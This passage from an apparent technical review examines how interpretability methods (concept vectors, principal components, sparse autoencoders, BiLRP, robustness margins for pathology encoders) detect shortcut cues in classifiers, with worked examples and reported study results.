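The skin classifier, a VGG-16 network, had to tell melanomas from other lesions. SemanticLens identified units for red skin and blue plasters that contributed strongly to the answer "other", and units for rulers that contributed slightly more to "melanoma". Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. In a separate repair, they retrained the network on pictures with such artefacts added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on pictures without artefacts, where accuracy for melanomas rose from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent.

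Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. With the 40 units removed, a reddish tint still lowered accuracy on the "other" lesions by more than 20 per cent. One might have expected the tint to help with these pictures, since the red skin units had counted as evidence for "other". The tint must have acted through the remaining 472 units, which SemanticLens had not linked to any artefact.

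## What if a shortcut is spread over many units?

A network can detect a shortcut reliably even if each unit responds to it only weakly. This may be why a reddish tint still affected the skin classifier after Dreyer and colleagues removed every unit they had linked to artefacts. An auditor can find such a cue by looking for a direction, or weighted combination of units, in a layer's activation space.

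### Why single units can mislead

Suppose a layer has 100 units that vary independently, and a watermark raises the activation of each by 0.2 standard deviations. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a shift of d standard deviations gives

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a single unit, d is 0.2 and the AUC is about 0.56, barely better than chance. If we add up all 100 activations, the watermark shifts the sum by 20 standard deviations of a single unit. The standard deviation of the sum is only √100 = 10 times that of a single unit, because independent variations partly cancel out. So d is 2 and the AUC is about 0.92.

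An auditor who tested the units one by one would find nothing remarkable, although the next layer could detect the watermark by adding them up. Removing ten units would hardly help, since the other 90 would still give an AUC of 0.91. This example assumes that the units are independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the AUC of the sum would be only 0.67.

The opposite problem is a unit that responds to several concepts, such as the one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, point out that the ResNet50 network in Singla and Feizi's study had only 2,048 units in its last hidden layer for 1,000 classes. Some units were therefore both core and spurious features for several classes, even though the pictures were quite different.

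### Directions for a concept the auditor can name

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find the direction for a concept from examples. The auditor runs two sets of pictures through the network, one showing the concept, such as a watermark, and one chosen at random. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept side.

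The next step measures how a class score h would change if the activations f(x) of a picture x moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Suppose a layer has two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the "boat" score on one picture is (2, −1), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the concept raises the score. If the gradient on another picture is (1, −2), S is −1.0. The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive.

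The TCAV score ignores the size of S, so it can hide a strong effect on a minority of pictures. If S is 5 on 20 boat pictures and −0.01 on the other 80, the TCAV score is 0.2, which looks as if the concept made the network less likely to answer "boat". In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that includes the size of S.

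Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and check whether the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, they used this test to rule out a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores match what a network uses by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. The captions were always right for one network, and a growing share were random for the other three. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each had learned from the object. All four networks used mainly the object to recognise cabs, but some relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people judged from heatmaps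 whether the object or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In two ImageNet classifiers, the method linked the concept "female" to the class "apron". It also found more reasonable links, such as "striped" to "zebra". Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered for "dumbbell".

The direction may also represent whatever appears alongside the concept in the examples. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes. If all of an auditor's watermark examples are photographs of cartons, the direction may partly represent cartons. Using the same photographs with and without a watermark, as in Bykov and colleagues' probe sets, avoids this.

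The method's main limitation for finding shortcuts is that the auditor must already suspect the cue in order to collect examples of it. Repairs that project a concept direction out of a model have the same problem because they need labels for the cue, which Delzer and Bender note are rarely available in practice.

### Components that vary within a class

Neuhaus and colleagues find directions without naming a concept first. For each training picture of a class, they multiply the activation of every unit in the last hidden layer by its weight for the class. This gives a list of contributions, ψ(x), whose sum is the class score apart from a constant. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how much the lists vary along them. Component l contributes

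αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

to the score, where ψ̄ is the average list for the class. The contributions of all the components, plus the sum of the average list, add up to the class score, again apart from the constant.

Take four boat pictures and two units that both respond partly to a tag:

| Picture | Contribution of unit 1 | Contribution of unit 2 | Score | First component | Second component |
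|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| No tag | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Tag | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 | +2 |
| Tag | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 | +2 |

Neither unit alone separates the pictures perfectly. The contributions vary most along the first component, where one unit rises as the other falls, but these changes cancel out in the score. The second component adds the two units together, and along it we can see that the tag raises the score by 4 points.

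The component with the most variation may not matter for the prediction, so Neuhaus and colleagues made a synthetic picture for each of the 128 components with the most variation, starting from plain grey. Like Singla and Feizi, they used an adversarially trained ResNet50. For each class, they kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to that class most confidently.

A researcher then looked at each component's synthetic picture, the five training pictures with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps for all six pictures. A component counted as spurious if the synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the object, the training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components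 in 233 classes remained.

The researchers looked for harmful shortcuts, which they define as cues that trigger a class even when the object is absent. For "hummingbird", the cue was a bird feeder, visible in 15 per cent of the training pictures. The five most important units in Singla and Feizi's network produced similar pictures of hummingbirds, which did not reveal the feeder. Other cues included graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus plants for "koala".

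To test the cues on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by αₗ. Among the top 625 for "freight car" that their network assigned to that class, three ordinary ImageNet classifiers gave the same label to 179 that showed no freight car. Some pictures of bees on a feeder were classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

They then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the object. The AUC measures how well a classifier's score for the class separates real test pictures of the class from these cue-only pictures.

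| Classifier | Trained on ImageNet only | Trained on ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 0.63 | – |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped, although some classes remained strongly affected. It may have helped because ImageNet-21k is a larger collection in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, have their own class.

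The AUCs are better for comparing classifiers than for estimating how often a cue causes mistakes. The test set contains only pictures that at least two of four classifiers, including the adversarially trained ResNet50, had assigned to the wrong class. Ordinary pictures of bird feeders would probably cause fewer errors.

Like Anders and colleagues' ranking of classes, the method can miss a cue that appears equally strongly in every picture of a class, because the components represent only what varies.

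### Learning a dictionary of features

Principal component analysis cannot find more directions than the layer has units, and the directions must be perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger set of directions, called features, and uses only a few of them to describe each input. The version in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) has 64 times as many features as the layer has units. It approximates the layer's activations x by

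x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active it is, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, so most features are inactive on any given input. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has learned three features: hull at (1, 0), sky at (0, 1) and tag at (0.6, 0.8). If a picture produces the activations (3, 4), the autoencoder can reconstruct them exactly as 3 of hull plus 4 of sky, a total activity of 7, or as 5 of tag, a total of 5. The penalty on total activity therefore favours the tag, even though no single unit represents it.

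An auditor can inspect a feature much as they would a unit, by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of patches, the feature's activation on each patch also shows where in the picture it responds. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to an object detector. The researchers looked at the 64 examples that activated each feature most, and judged a feature that responded to hands to be spurious.

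There are usually too many features to inspect, so the auditor needs to rank them by their effect on the prediction. The auditor can estimate this effect quickly by multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. If the tag feature has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.4, switching it off should lower the score by about 2. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that combines the gradients at ten points between the feature's normal value and zero.

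### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly.

Their ranking left 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that activated each one and the words it made the model more likely to produce, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Many of these promoted words associated with women. They switched off the 55 features and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often its answers matched the person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender. A classifier that did not use gender would match gender about 50 per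 cent of the time.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 units switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers also tried to judge individual units by hand, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. For the comparison in the table, they instead used the balanced data to choose the 55 units with the largest effect on gender predictions. The features did much better, even though they were chosen without the balanced data.

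This is good evidence that people can recognise a shortcut from features when they cannot from units. But the researchers had planted the shortcut, and gender is easy to recognise in text. The method does not require the auditor to know the cue, but the experiment did not test whether an auditor who didn't know the cue would find it.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with a faster way of selecting features and got similar accuracy with fewer features. Because both studies used the same biographies, the second adds little evidence about other kinds of shortcut.

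### Would a simpler method do as well?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. They used 113 datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. Adding sparse autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not improve average performance, even when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other.

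One of their datasets, for telling human text from ChatGPT's, contained a shortcut. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers looked at the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But the plain probe led to the same conclusion, because it was most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of other text.

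The probe required only the task's labels and a person to read the text that activated it most, so nobody had to name punctuation in advance. An auditor should therefore try a probe first, since it takes less work than a sparse autoencoder. Its disadvantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, is that it gives one direction that combines everything useful for the task. If a classifier uses punctuation and three weaker cues, the text that activates the probe most may show only punctuation, while a sparse autoencoder could list the cues separately.

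Automatic labels for features can also be wrong. One feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but a language model had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even a correct label can be too broad. A feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the phrase into French.

### Recent results on images

Studies of vision models have mostly recovered known shortcuts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven of the ImageNet classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had found shortcuts. For each class, the researchers took one picture containing the cue and traced the features that led to the prediction. They found the cue every time, including the graffiti for "freight car", and switching off its feature made the model rely less on the cue. But they chose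 pictures that contained the cue, which an auditor who does not know the cue cannot do.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to remove this requirement with cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the computation between layers. The learned weights show how strongly each feature affects later ones on any input. They multiply each weight by how often its two features are active together, because a large weight between features that never occur together has no practical effect.

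To check the resulting map, the researchers replaced the ten most important features for a class with their average values. Across 50 ImageNet classes, this lowered a CLIP model's accuracy from 60 to 22 per cent, while replacing random features did not lower it. The accuracy of another model, DINO, fell only from 76 to 62 per cent, so its map probably captures less of what the model uses. The researchers then searched the map for shortcuts by comparing the strength of each connection with how often the connected features occur together. They call this the first work that aims to discover shortcuts without domain knowledge, but SpRAy had the same aim in 2019.

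Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten features could recover up to 87.8 per cent of a model's performance on later tasks. An auditor could easily inspect ten features, but a rare shortcut could be in what those features leave out. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated the search for spurious features in a model of chest X-rays. Penalising the model's reliance on these features during training brought worst-group accuracy to its ceiling. However, the data contained a known shortcut, and the paper comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

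### Unstable, merged and missing features

One objection to sparse autoencoders is that two training runs on the same model can produce different features. Suppose a layer encodes a colour cast as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The autoencoder divides this range among a few features, and one run may place a feature at 30 degrees and another at 45. Neither placement is wrong, but the number of "colour cast" features depends partly on the run. Principal component analysis has no random starting point, so it normally gives the same components every time.

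An unstable feature can still lead the auditor to a real shortcut, because the auditor can test the suspected cue directly on pictures. Instability matters more when the auditor finds nothing, since another run might have revealed the cue. Training several autoencoders and comparing their features would help but take more computation.

The sparsity penalty can also encourage features to merge when their cues occur together. If "carton" has the direction (1, 0) and "watermark" has (0, 1), describing a picture with both as (1, 1) takes a total activity of 2. A single feature for "carton with watermark" would need only √2 ≈ 1.41. This is a problem for auditors because a shortcut, by definition, often occurs with its class. The merged feature's top pictures would all show cartons, so an auditor might label it "carton" and overlook the watermark. Comparing these pictures with pictures of cartons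 that do not activate the feature could reveal the watermark.

A larger dictionary leaves more room for separate features, but it can also split one cue into many. A watermark, for example, might get a separate feature for each class, none of which ranks high. There is no obviously correct size. Chen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but had features that were harder to interpret, and they settled on 6,144 features. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, dictionary size made little difference to how well the features predicted labels.

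The autoencoder may also miss the shortcut. Suppose a tag contributes 5 units of activation on one picture in a thousand. Leaving it out adds only 25 / 1,000 = 0.025 to the average squared error, while leaving out a common feature that contributes 1 unit on half the pictures adds 0.5. So an autoencoder with too few features will tend to drop the tag. Marks and colleagues report that their autoencoders left between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. They include this error in their ranking, so an auditor can at least see when a prediction depends heavily on something the features don't capture.

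*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. Using one in the profession test raised accuracy by only 1.7 per cent, although gender is not a rare concept in biographies. The auditor must also decide what the autoencoder should specialise in, which is difficult if the shortcut is unknown.

Finally, a cue may have no direction. Suppose two units are both 1 or both −1 when a tag is present, and have opposite signs when it is absent. Each unit averages 0 with or without the tag, and no weighted sum of the two can fully separate pictures with the tag from those without it. But their product is always 1 with the tag and −1 without it, and a later layer could learn to use this. Fel and colleagues found a similar effect in a model trained on bird pictures. After they projected out the direction of an unwanted concept, a method that used products of activations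 could still recover the concept.

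## Can shortcuts be seen in models trained without labels?

Many image classifiers now combine an encoder, a large network that turns a picture into a representation, with a small classifier that turns the representation into an answer. Developers train the encoder once on a huge collection of pictures without class labels. Other people then build classifiers on it for tasks the developers may never have considered. If the encoder represents the printed text on an X-ray more strongly than the lungs, every X-ray classifier built on it may pick up the same shortcut.

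An encoder has no class score to start a heatmap from. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues start instead from either the similarity between the representations of two pictures or an anomaly score, which measures how far a picture is from normal ones.

### Explaining a similarity

The similarity of pictures x and x′ is the dot product of their representations. If Φₖ(x) is the activation of unit k on picture x, then

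y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′)

A method called BiLRP divides y among pairs of pixels, one from each picture. It works backwards through the layers, like layer-wise relevance propagation. Let zⱼₖ be the input that unit j sends to unit k on the first picture, and zⱼ′ₖ′ the input that unit j′ sends to unit k′ on the second. The pair (j, j′) then receives

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ (zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ / Σᵢᵢ′ zᵢₖ zᵢ′ₖ′) · Rₖₖ′

A quicker calculation gives the same result. For each unit of the representation, the auditor computes an ordinary heatmap for each of the two pictures and multiplies every pixel score in one heatmap by every pixel score in the other. The auditor then adds up the products for each pixel pair over all the units.

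The two hidden units of the toy network from the first section can serve as an encoder. Unit 1 computes 3 × tag + 0.5 × hull, and unit 2 computes −1 × tag + 1.5 × hull. Picture A has a tag of 1 and a hull of 2, so its representation is (4, 2). Picture B has a tag of 1 and a hull of 1, so its representation is (3.5, 0.5). Their similarity is 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 15. In each cell of the table, the first number comes from unit 1 and the second from unit 2.

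| | Tag of B | Hull of B |
|---|---|---|
| Tag of A | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| Hull of A | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 |

The pictures are similar mainly because both have a tag, which accounts for 10 of the 15 points. The zeros are a coincidence of these weights. In a real network, the tag in one picture can also pair with something else in the other.

A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so there are about 2.5 billion ways to pair a pixel from one such picture with a pixel from another. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore add up the scores within patches and draw only the strongest connections, as lines between the two pictures.

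A BiLRP drawing is still a local explanation, and a dataset has far too many pairs of pictures to inspect. The researchers showed selected pairs and supported them with summaries of whole datasets, such as t-SNE plots of the representations and average heatmaps for later classifiers. BiLRP needs no labels, but the researchers mostly showed pairs from the same class, so the labels of a later task helped them choose which pairs to examine.

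### X-rays, trucks and fish

The medical example used PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model further trained on radiology pictures and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues built a classifier on it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All 342 positive pictures and 193 negatives came from a collection on GitHub. Another 2,597 negatives came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. It classified every NIH picture in the test set correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub pictures was only 75.2 per cent. It wrongly classified 40 per cent of the GitHub negatives as positive, or 10 of just 25 pictures.

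BiLRP showed that text-like annotations made the COVID-19 pictures similar to one another. In the classifier's heatmaps, marks in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The NIH negatives typically had marks there, while the marks on the GitHub negatives looked different, which would explain the false alarms. But the researchers compared two collections instead of erasing the annotations, and the collections probably differ in other ways too.

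In a second test, with eight ImageNet classes of truck, the researchers did edit the pictures. For CLIP, a logo in the lower left corner contributed to the similarity between pictures of garbage trucks. The researchers put a similar logo on all 400 test pictures, so it no longer indicated the class. In a third test, with 16 classes of fish, the encoders responded to the people holding the fish. For this test, the researchers kept only the pictures with people and reweighted the classes.

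They compared CLIP with two encoders trained on pictures alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and with an ordinary network trained on class labels. The table gives the accuracies from the preprint.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
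| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is good evidence that CLIP relies on the logo. Only CLIP lost much accuracy, and it answered "garbage truck" in 55.1 per cent of its errors on pictures with the logo, compared with less than 15 per cent for the other models. Removing the ten channels in an early layer that responded most to text restored CLIP's accuracy on these pictures to 85.0 per cent without lowering it on the originals. Removing 20 channels lowered accuracy on both sets of pictures to 81.2 per cent.

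The fish result is harder to interpret because the pictures with people also differ from the rest in other ways. The network trained with labels lost 4.3 points on pictures without people, more than any of the encoders. The pattern of errors is more convincing. When every picture contained people, over 70 per cent of the errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins were answers from the six classes in which people appear most often, compared with 55.4 per cent for the network trained with labels.

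### How training without labels can favour a cue

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come less from the data than from what the encoder has to learn. CLIP has to match pictures with captions, and printed words or a face often identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same picture. A person in the middle will usually appear in both crops, so the encoder can match them without representing the fish. A logo in the corner often falls outside a crop, which may be why these two encoders barely responded to it.

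A classifier trained on an encoder's features needs larger weights to use the features that the encoder represents weakly. If the encoder represents a person with an activation of 10 and the shape of a fish with an activation of 1, the classifier needs a weight of 0.5 to get 5 points from the person and a weight of 5 to get 5 points from the fish. Training often penalises the squares of the weights, here 0.25 and 25. So if people mostly pose with certain species, the classifier will tend to use the people, rather than the shape of the fish, to identify the species.

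The argument has some gaps. CLIP differs from the other encoders in both its training data and its objective, so comparing them does not separate the effects of the two. The labelled data also matter, because all the positives in the COVID-19 task came from one collection. Any mark of that collection would have helped to predict the label, whichever encoder was used.

### Explaining an anomaly score

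Factories use anomaly detection to find defective products after training on pictures of good ones. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which compares pixels directly and is not a neural network. Its score for a picture x is roughly the squared distance to the nearest training pictures uⱼ:

o(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. The explanation first divides the score among the training pictures, giving most of it to the nearest, and then divides each share among the pixels according to how much the two pictures differ there. The researchers also rewrote each picture as a sum of waves, which leaves the score unchanged but shows how much of it comes from broad shapes and how much from fine detail.

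They averaged these contributions over all defective test images in MVTec-AD, a benchmark of industrial products. Part of the score came from fine detail unrelated to the defects, such as specks on pills and toothbrush bristles.

Suppose a cracked bottle differs from the nearest good one by 0.8 at a single crack pixel and, because of noise, by 0.1 at each of 64 background pixels. The crack adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the squared distance and the noise adds 64 × 0.1² = 0.64, for a total score of 1.28. A good bottle with the same noise scores 0.64, so a threshold of 1 separates the two. If better software removes the noise, the cracked bottle scores only 0.64 and passes inspection.

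When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a method of shrinking photographs that smooths out fine detail, the share of missed defects likewise rose, from 4 to 26 per cent across five types of product. The F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a detector that does use a neural network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring all pictures before training and testing raised the two detectors' scores with the new shrinking method to 0.93 and 0.96.

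Kauffmann and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, but unlike the horse tag, the noise in the bottle example does not correlate with the label, because it is the same on good and defective products. The detector fails because its threshold depends on the noise.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

The most extensive recent evidence on shared encoders comes from pathology, where models analyse small patches of microscope images of tissue. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so their images differ in characteristic ways.

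De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar representations. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same type of cancer divided by the number from the same centre. If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75.

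Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier built on it identified the centre with 99 per cent accuracy but the cancer type with only 83 per cent. De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the same answer as the patches nearest to it. With Phikon-v2, over 95 per cent of the closest neighbours behind a wrong answer came from the same centre as the patch, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

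Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended this work to 20 encoders and found weaknesses in all of them. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, describes a case in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. Such errors would matter in a clinic, but these occurred on benchmark data, not in patients' diagnoses.

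Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compare distances instead of counting neighbours. For each patch, they take the mean distance a to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from other hospitals, and the mean distance b to the five nearest with a different class from the same hospital. The margin is

(b − a) / (b + a)

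If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, the margin is −0.2, which means the hospital influences which patches are close together more than the tissue does.

On 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue, the 20 encoders' median margins ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for CONCH and Virchow2. Yet Hibou-L and CONCH both told tumour from normal tissue with 97 per cent accuracy, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. Even with Virchow2, 13 per cent of patches had a margin of zero or below.

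Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and tissue class were increasingly correlated. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.93 on hospitals from the training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 on new ones. An auditor can thus get a useful warning from the margin before anyone trains a classifier, although it ranked encoders by accuracy loss little better than the older index did.

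Even an encoder that wasn't trained on tissue images can encode which hospital an image came from. Grisi and colleagues tested DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, and could identify the hospital from its representations with 91 per cent accuracy. The hospital's signature seems to be plainly visible in the images, so finding it in an encoder isn't by itself a sign of faulty training.

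A classifier may not rely on the hospital even when the encoder's features reveal it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Zhang on the encoder UNI. Removing most of the hospital information lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, several encoders were fairly robust to changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains.

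### Auditing an encoder before its task is known

An auditor can say most about an encoder when people will use its similarity scores directly, for example to search for pictures like a given one, because BiLRP then explains the actual output. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that a picture's camera model and JPEG compression can affect such searches, even with general encoders like CLIP.

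The similarity between two pictures can be misleading about what a classifier trained on the representation will use. If both pictures have the activations from the earlier example, 10 for the person and 1 for the fish, the person contributes 100 points to their similarity and the fish only 1. A classifier can still give the person a weight of 0 and use only the fish. The auditor can warn that the person is an easy cue, but whether a classifier uses it depends on its training data.

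The auditor also cannot say whether a cue is a shortcut without knowing the task. Printed text is a shortcut for recognising garbage trucks but not for reading road signs, so making a shared encoder ignore it would help some users and harm others. It is also hard to say whether a patient's hospital is a shortcut, because some hospitals treat more severe cases. According to the review, forcing a model to ignore differences between hospitals can remove medically useful information along with the shortcut.

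The hospital measures also require that somebody has recorded the cue. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin cannot detect an unknown cue, and that a hospital label combines stain, scanner and other causes. BiLRP needs no such record, but a person has to recognise the cue in the pairs they inspect.

Once the task is known, the auditor can check how well the origin of the pictures alone predicts the answer. Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, call for this control in pathology benchmarks. After removing the confounding effect of origin, they found that models could still recover some information about the disease from 245 slides of brain and spinal cord tissue that pathologists normally consider non-diagnostic.

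## Do the methods find shortcuts nobody suspected?

There is good evidence that some explanation methods can confirm that a model uses a visible shortcut the auditor already suspects, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays. There is much less evidence that these methods help people discover shortcuts they had not thought of.

### Planting a shortcut

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a real network, so researchers cannot tell how many a method missed. They can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a cue to the training pictures of one class, train a network on them and check that the network relies on the cue. Then they test whether the explanation shows the cue, or whether a person reading the explanation notices it.

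The check matters because a network may use a planted cue only a little. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two species of block-like animals that differ in the position of their legs, and made the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks correlate with the species. Changing only the colour flipped 7.1 per cent of the network's answers, and changing only the shape flipped 3.9 per cent. Changing the background, which had no connection with the species, still flipped 2.6 per cent. Colour shifted the score in a consistent direction, while the background shifted it at random.

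Researchers also need clean networks, trained without the cue, to measure false alarms. In Achtibat and colleagues' test with a black border, participants raised a false alarm in 27 per cent of the cases where the border did not affect the prediction. If the border affected only 100 of 1,000 predictions, participants would correctly flag 89 and wrongly flag 243, so almost three quarters of their alarms would be false.

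### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know about it. Their networks estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. As the shortcut, the researchers planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in a single class.

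The test to confirm that a network relied on a cue was to add the cue to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of its answers switched to the cue's class. A clean network had to stay below 10 per cent for every cue and class.

The tests covered four kinds of heatmap (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), TCAV, and influence functions. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affected the network's error on a given test picture. Of these methods, only TCAV describes how a network treats a whole class.

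The researchers measured the heatmaps' structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges in the table cover the four kinds of heatmap on the hand X-rays.

| Images compared | What a high value means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's heatmap on a picture with the cue, and a map of the cue alone | The heatmap shows the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
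| Shortcut and clean networks' heatmaps on a picture without the cue | Nothing warns an auditor who has no picture with the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut and clean networks' heatmaps on a picture with the cue | The clean network looks as suspicious as the other | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm a visible cue the auditor already suspects, but do not reliably reveal an unknown one. They also found that heatmaps often highlight the tag even when the network does not use it. Clark and colleagues later found the same for watermarks.

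The second row supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Three of the four kinds of heatmap scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which the researchers class as weak similarity, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. But an auditor usually has no clean copy of the network to compare against, and heatmaps from two clean networks might differ just as much. The result for blur is also uncertain, because the appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison as in the first row.

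For the TCAV test on hand X-rays, a radiologist marked anatomical concepts such as finger joints and the wrist. When the researchers included the planted cue as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The anatomical concepts alone showed no significant difference between shortcut and clean networks, so an auditor who did not think to test "tag" would have missed that shortcut. TCAV raised no false alarms for the clean networks.

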